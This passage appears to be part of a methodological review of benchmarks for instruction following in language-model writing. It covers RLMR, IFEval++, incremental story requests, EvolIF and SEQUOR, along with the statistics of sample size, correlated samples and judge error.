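Here *n* is the number of responses, *k* the number that violate a constraint, *r*_max the highest quality score among the violating responses, and Σᵢ *r*ᵢ the sum of the quality scores. Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 4, only the one with 8 breaks a constraint, and *γ* is 1. The penalty is then (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. Subtracting it from the 8 makes the scores 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5, so only the response that scored 7 is above average.

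The first column of results shows how often a judge preferred the model's output to a reference that experts had chosen as the best of six models' responses. The other columns show results on tests of instruction following.

| Training reward | Preferred to the reference | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Compliance only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
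| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on either score alone lowered the other, much as training on program checks lowered answer quality in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. RLMR beat the average on all three measures, even without its extra step of discarding groups of responses that offered little to learn from. People preferred RLMR's output to the average's in 33.5% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses, so the advantage is less obvious to readers than the table suggests.

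One of Liao and colleagues' examples suggests that meeting some of the constraints in creative writing can be better than meeting none, although they justify the strict check by arguing that it is just as bad. In the example, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter that opens and closes with specified sentences. The model trained only on quality wrote a warm letter without the required opening. The model trained on the average included both sentences but filled the space between them with stock phrases. In their assessment, the warm letter gets 3 points and the compliant one gets 2. The doctor could add the missing sentence to the warm letter in a few seconds, but would have to rewrite most of the compliant one.

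### Do more constraints make the writing worse?

If constraints lower quality, a model's quality score depends partly on how many constraints the test includes. CS4, a 2024 story-writing test cited in *CreativityPrism* (2025), uses this idea to measure creativity by controlling the number of constraints in each request. The reasoning is that a model can answer "write a story about a lighthouse keeper" with a familiar plot, but each added constraint rules out more of these plots, so a model that relies on them should do worse as constraints are added.

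In newer results, more detailed instructions don't always come with worse writing. In Feng and colleagues' test, 13 of 14 models scored higher when following a detailed outline than when writing from a short instruction, though the two tasks used different prompts. GPT-5.2 scored 7.89 with the outline and 7.37 without it. An outline limits what a model can write but also supplies part of the plan, whereas forbidding the letter "e" only limits it.

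Comparing different models can't reveal the trade-off either, because it concerns what happens to one model's writing when the request changes, and stronger models tend to be better at both compliance and quality. Among the seven models that Li and colleagues examined closely, the rank correlation between form and overall quality was 0.61.

To measure how constraints affect quality, an evaluator could ask the same model for poems on the same subjects with 0, 5, 10 and 20 constraints, and have readers score the poems without seeing the constraints. As a control, the evaluator could use constraints that the model's unconstrained poem already met, as Qi and colleagues did for mathematics and programming. The original poem shows that writing at least that good is possible under these constraints. If quality still falls, the cause is the model's difficulty in handling a long list of instructions,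 and a better model could avoid the drop.

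## Measuring reliability across repetitions, rewordings and conversations

A model that writes one winter poem without naming the season might manage it every time or only one time in three. An evaluator can't tell which from a single output, so they need many outputs and need to know how much evidence those outputs provide.

### What a score on a sample can show

Small failure rates add up when a prompt has several constraints. If a model meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

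A test score is also only an estimate, because another set of similar prompts would give a slightly different result. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 75.5% and 84.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

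This formula is misleading when a sample contains no violations. If 50 poems all follow the rule, it gives a margin of zero, although the model may still break the rule occasionally. A model with a true violation rate of 6% would produce 50 clean poems about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰), so the result only rules out rates above roughly 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit. Showing that violations occur less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 clean outputs.

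### Why ten samples are not ten trials

Models usually choose words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce one poem that follows the instructions and another that breaks them. Sampling each prompt several times measures this variation. Outputs from the same prompt share its difficulty, so ten outputs for each of 300 prompts give less information than 3,000 independent trials. If a prompt almost always leads a model to write "winter", the tenth output adds little to the first few.

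Dong and colleagues had four models answer every IFEval prompt ten times. Llama-3.3-70B scored 92.1% when it answered each prompt once. If every answer had an independent 92.1% chance of passing, the model would pass all ten attempts on 44% of prompts. It passed all ten on 85.6%, so its failures were concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

A standard correction estimates how many independent outputs the sample is worth:

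effective sample size = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* the number of samples per prompt, and *ρ* the correlation between the results of two samples from the same prompt. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten samples from each of 300 prompts give about as much precision as 545 independent outputs. The margin of error on a score of 80% is then 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for 3,000 independent outputs. Three samples from each of 1,000 prompts also produce 3,000 outputs, but reduce the margin to 2.0 points. Adding prompts therefore makes the average score more precise than adding the same number of outputs as extra samples, but only repeated samples can show which prompts a model handles inconsistently.

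### IFEval++ and near-identical prompts

Users don't all phrase a request the same way, and a model that handles one version may fail another. Dong and colleagues' test, IFEval++, which they presented at the ACL conference in 2026, measures this with groups of similar prompts that they call cousins. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes every prompt in it:

reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts in the group, otherwise 0

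The model's score is the average over all groups. When *k* is 1, this is ordinary prompt-level accuracy.

Each of the 541 groups contains one original IFEval prompt and nine cousins written by a language model, three of each type. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. These are examples of its cousins:

- A rephrased prompt asks for the same post in different words.
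- A prompt with a distractor adds a compatible constraint, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraint.
- A reconfigured prompt changes the constraint slightly, for example to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no adjustable setting, the task changes instead.

A second model checks that each cousin prompt is clear, possible to follow, and consistent with the code that will score the response. When Dong and colleagues tested this checker on 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors, it caught 2,997.

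The IFEval++ evaluation covered 46 models, always taking the most likely next token so that chance played no part. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score still fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on groups of ten prompts. The very small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rankings also changed, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts to seventh on IFEval++.

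Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if none of the ten is harder than the original, so the 61.8% figure doesn't mean that rewording a prompt makes the model fail 61.8% more often. If Qwen3-0.6B had an independent 58% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten less than 1% of the time, far below its actual 22.2%. For a user who sends one prompt, the average pass rate across the cousins is more informative. For example, six leading models obeyed bans on particular words 94.3% of the time on average, but did so in all ten versions for only 69.8% of the groups.

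To see how much of the drop comes from repetition alone, we can compare ten cousins with ten samples of the original prompt.

| Model | One prompt, one answer | Same prompt, passed ten times | Ten cousins, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Changing the prompt lowers each model's score by another 12 to 18 points. Rewording explains only part of this drop, because the other cousin prompts also change what the model has to do. Llama-3.3-70B passed the original and all three rephrased prompts in 88.9% of groups, but passed the original and all three distractor prompts in 80.0%. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, just changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

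Requiring ten passes also magnifies mistakes in the test. If a random 1% of the cousins were faulty, about 9% of groups would contain at least one, and no model could pass those groups. Dong and colleagues reasonably cite GPT-5's score as evidence that most prompts are valid, but the score doesn't show how many of the 22% of groups that GPT-5 failed contain a faulty prompt.

### The same story request, whole or in pieces

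People often develop a story with a model over several messages instead of writing a complete brief. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, tested whether this affects the result. They gave six small open models each of 160 story requests written by people, both all at once and in pieces over five to nine messages. When the request came in pieces, the model replied after each message.

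One request is for a story about an android who maintains a spaceship and believes she is the last human alive. The story must address her as "you", include the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that a broken memory chip makes her think she is human, and end with her opening a room of sleeping children. When the request is split across several messages, the first mentions only that the story is about an android maintenance worker. The model has already written four replies by the time a message mentions the memory chip.

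Singh and colleagues scored only the final reply, using the same checklist for both versions. Judges that didn't know which version they were reading scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average was the compliance score. They also rated five aspects of the writing from 1 to 5.

To combine compliance with structure, Singh and colleagues defined Creative Integrity:

Creative Integrity = *A* × (*S* − 1) / 4

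Here *A* is compliance and *S* is the rating for structure and coherence. A story that meets 80% of its criteria and gets 3 for structure scores 0.8 × 2/4, or 0.40. A story with the lowest structure rating scores zero, even if it meets all its criteria.

Average Creative Integrity fell from 0.488 when models received the whole request at once to 0.347 when they received it in pieces. The models kept 71.2% of their original score, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.2% to 74.3%. Gemma 4 12B kept 87.8%, while IBM's Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45.4%.

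The separate scores are more informative. A positive difference favours the whole request.

| Measure | Whole | In pieces | Difference | Difference at equal compliance | Difference, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Structure and coherence | 3.23 | 2.76 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Craft | 3.04 | 2.80 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Genre effectiveness | 3.13 | 2.90 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
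| Characterisation | 2.63 | 2.58 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.19 |
| Originality | 2.45 | 2.53 | −0.08 | −0.36 | 0.19 |

Compliance and structure were worse for all six models when the request came in pieces. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model given the whole request can plan the story around it, while a model that has already begun writing tends to patch in each new requirement.

They emphasise that structure was still worse in the 180 pairs whose two stories had equal compliance. But choosing these pairs lowered the difference on every quality measure, by 0.24 to 0.36 points. The difference in structure fell too, and stayed positive because it started highest. Pairs with equal compliance may be unusual, for instance because the model wrote an especially weak story from the whole request. The comparison shows that compliance scores don't capture some of the damage to structure, but it doesn't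 show how much of that damage comes from the way the model received the request.

The later messages may also be ambiguous. "End the story with her opening a hidden room" doesn't tell the model to rewrite the whole story, so it could reasonably reply with just a new ending. A judge who saw only that reply would find it incomplete. An evaluator could test this by ending the conversation with "Now write out the complete story".

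#### Checking the checklists and the judges

A language model extracted the checklists from the complete requests. Singh and colleagues compared 36 of the 160 tasks with their checklists by hand and found a systematic extraction error. They corrected it and ran automatic consistency checks on the rest. Since both versions share a checklist, an extraction error affects both compliance scores, but it can still distort the difference between them if it adds a criterion that one version is more likely to meet. A random sample of 36 would also have about a 12% chance of missing an error that affected 8 of the 160 checklists.

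Three people rated 50 pairs of stories without knowing which story was written from the whole request and which was written in pieces. They agreed little on individual scores, with agreement of 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality on a kappa-like scale. Their average ratings still clearly favoured the whole-request stories on structure, which scored higher in 35 pairs and lower in 10. The originality result is uncertain because the judges slightly favoured the stories written in pieces, while the people slightly favoured the others by a margin that could be due to chance.

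The six models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so larger models might lose less. Their results ranged from 45.4% to 87.8%, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model.

### EvolIF: conversations that last until patience runs out

Tests with a fixed number of messages can't show how long a strong model would keep following instructions. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvolIF, in which a simulated user continues the conversation until the model fails three times in a row.

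The user starts with three points of patience. Each failure removes one point, and each success restores all three. (The published formula swaps these two cases, but the surrounding text describes the rule given here.) A turn consists of one message from the user and the model's reply, and it succeeds only if the reply meets every constraint in force. At each turn, the user can continue the current topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and can add, change or remove constraints. Programs check nine groups of constraints, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three, which concern emotion, style and the reader's age.

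Jia and colleagues tested ten models on 150 conversations. These are some of the averages per conversation:

| Model | Turns before the end | Successful turns | Longest run of successes | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.6% |

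Robustness is the share of successful turns in each conversation, averaged over conversations. Its maximum is below 100% because a conversation that runs to its natural end always finishes with three failures. If such a conversation has 19 turns, for example, it can score at most 84%.

Failures came in clusters. GPT-5 failed on 27% of its turns. If those failures were independent, three in a row would take about 68 turns on average, but GPT-5's conversations lasted only 19. After a failure, it succeeded on the next turn only 29% of the time, averaged over conversations.

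Clustered failures don't prove that the model forgot the instruction. A constraint normally stays in force for several turns, so a model that can't meet it will fail repeatedly even if the instruction is still in its context. The ten models obeyed bans on words, the easiest constraints, 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 35.6% for the hardest, which required a word to appear an exact number of times. Counting is difficult even in a single message, as IFEval++ also found for length limits.

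The number of conversations still running drops steeply around turns 4–5 and 11–12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as signs that models can no longer track the accumulated constraints. A simpler explanation for the first drop is that no conversation can end before turn 3, so those with a constraint the model can't meet from the start all end soon after that turn. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, attributes such failures partly to weak control over which instructions take priority.

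### SEQUOR: following a constraint for fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring forgetting. Its test has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The user asks a new question at every turn, and some constraints apply throughout.

The constraints come from real conversations with chatbots. Canaverde and colleagues kept those that applied to many tasks, that models usually broke when not asked to follow them, and that three judges assessed consistently. The second filter serves the same purpose as the baseline in a forbidden-subject test. This left 1,446 constraints, such as using no pronouns.

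The experiments varied when the model received the constraints. Accuracy is the share of replies that met every active constraint, and the table shows how far it fell between the first and last turns.

| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more added | 63% | 40% |
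| Random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The figures in the paper's abstract are close to those for Gemini, the best model overall, so they understate the typical decline.

Some of the 63% fall is unavoidable, because three constraints are harder to meet than one. But accuracy after the third constraint was also lower than for models given all three at the start. In Singh and colleagues' stories, models also did worse when the same kind of instructions arrived gradually.

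The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from conversations in which a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, then fell again. Models could therefore still follow a new instruction late in a conversation, but they followed it less well as more turns passed. Only one constraint was active at a time, so a build-up of constraints can't explain the decline.

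When a conversation became too long for a model's input limit, the software removed the oldest messages, which could include a constraint given only at the start. This removal can't explain the decline in the random mix, where every active constraint appeared within the last 15 turns.

Once a model has broken a constraint, its later replies may copy the style of the earlier ones even though the instruction is still available, so "forgetting" may not be the right description. An evaluator could test this by repeating the constraint near the end of some conversations and replacing the model's earlier violations with compliant replies in others. If the model follows the constraint again in the second group, that would suggest it had been imitating its own mistakes.

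#### Testing the judges on deliberate violations

Canaverde and colleagues checked their judges on 500 pairs of a task and a constraint. For each pair, they told Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 to each write one answer that obeyed the constraint and one that violated it. They used these instructions as the gold labels, and people inspected only some of the answers.

GPT-oss-120B detected 98.8% of the violations but wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant answers. GLM-4.7 wrongly failed 8.9%, but GPT-oss-120B was chosen as the judge because it was more efficient.

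Both figures need some caution. Some of the supposedly compliant answers may have broken the constraint, in which case the judge was right to fail them. Deliberate violations may also be easier to spot than the slips a model makes after 40 turns.

These mistakes compound when several constraints are active. The judge passed 88.3% of compliant answers for one constraint, so if its errors are independent, it would pass only 69% of replies that satisfy three. A model that never broke a rule would appear to get worse as the user added constraints. The judge's errors can't explain the decline under a single constraint unless later replies are also harder to judge.

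### Building a fair test set

The first requirement is prompts and constraints that the models haven't seen. Rewording a public test is not enough, because developers can train on its constraint types, a problem IFBench was designed to expose. IFEval++ and EvolIF both build on IFEval's published prompts. When Dong and colleagues trained a small model on other variants of those prompts, its reliability on IFEval++ steadily improved, while training on unrelated instructions slightly reduced its reliability. An evaluator can write new requests, invent some new types of constraint, and keep part of the set private for testing later models.

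The prompts should range from easy to difficult, and evaluators should report results separately for each level of difficulty, as with forbidden words sorted by semantic pressure. Evaluators should also fix the mix of prompts before comparing models. Singh and colleagues tripled the number of comedy tasks after weak results in a pilot, so comedy makes up 60 of their 160 tasks. When they repeated the analysis with equal weight for each genre, the difference in structure rose only from 0.48 to 0.49.

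A reasonable test of short creative requests might use 300 tasks, with an original prompt and two rewordings of each, and three samples per prompt, for 2,700 outputs in total. The evaluator can report the average pass rate, the share of prompts on which all three samples pass, and the share of tasks on which all nine outputs pass. The evaluator should keep rewordings with identical constraints separate from versions that change a number or add a requirement. To test conversations, the evaluator can give the same request all at once, in pieces over several turns, and in pieces with a final reminder of every constraint.

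To calculate the uncertainty, the evaluator has to treat the task, not the output, as the unit. Singh and colleagues did this with a bootstrap. They drew 160 tasks at random from their set of 160, allowing repeats, kept all six models' results for each task drawn, and recalculated the score. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval.

Comparisons between models should use the same prompts and count the prompts on which the results differ. Suppose model A passes 80% of 300 prompts and model B passes 76%, with 30 prompts that only A passes and 18 that only B passes. The difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. If we ignored the fact that both models answered the same prompts, the margin would be 6.6 points.

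A small test can produce much the same ranking as a larger one while leaving the scores uncertain. In EvolIF, the models ranked in much the same order on 30 conversations as on all 150, but GPT-5's robustness was 71.2% on the smaller set and 66.4% on the full one. That 4.8-point difference is almost as large as the 5.6-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.
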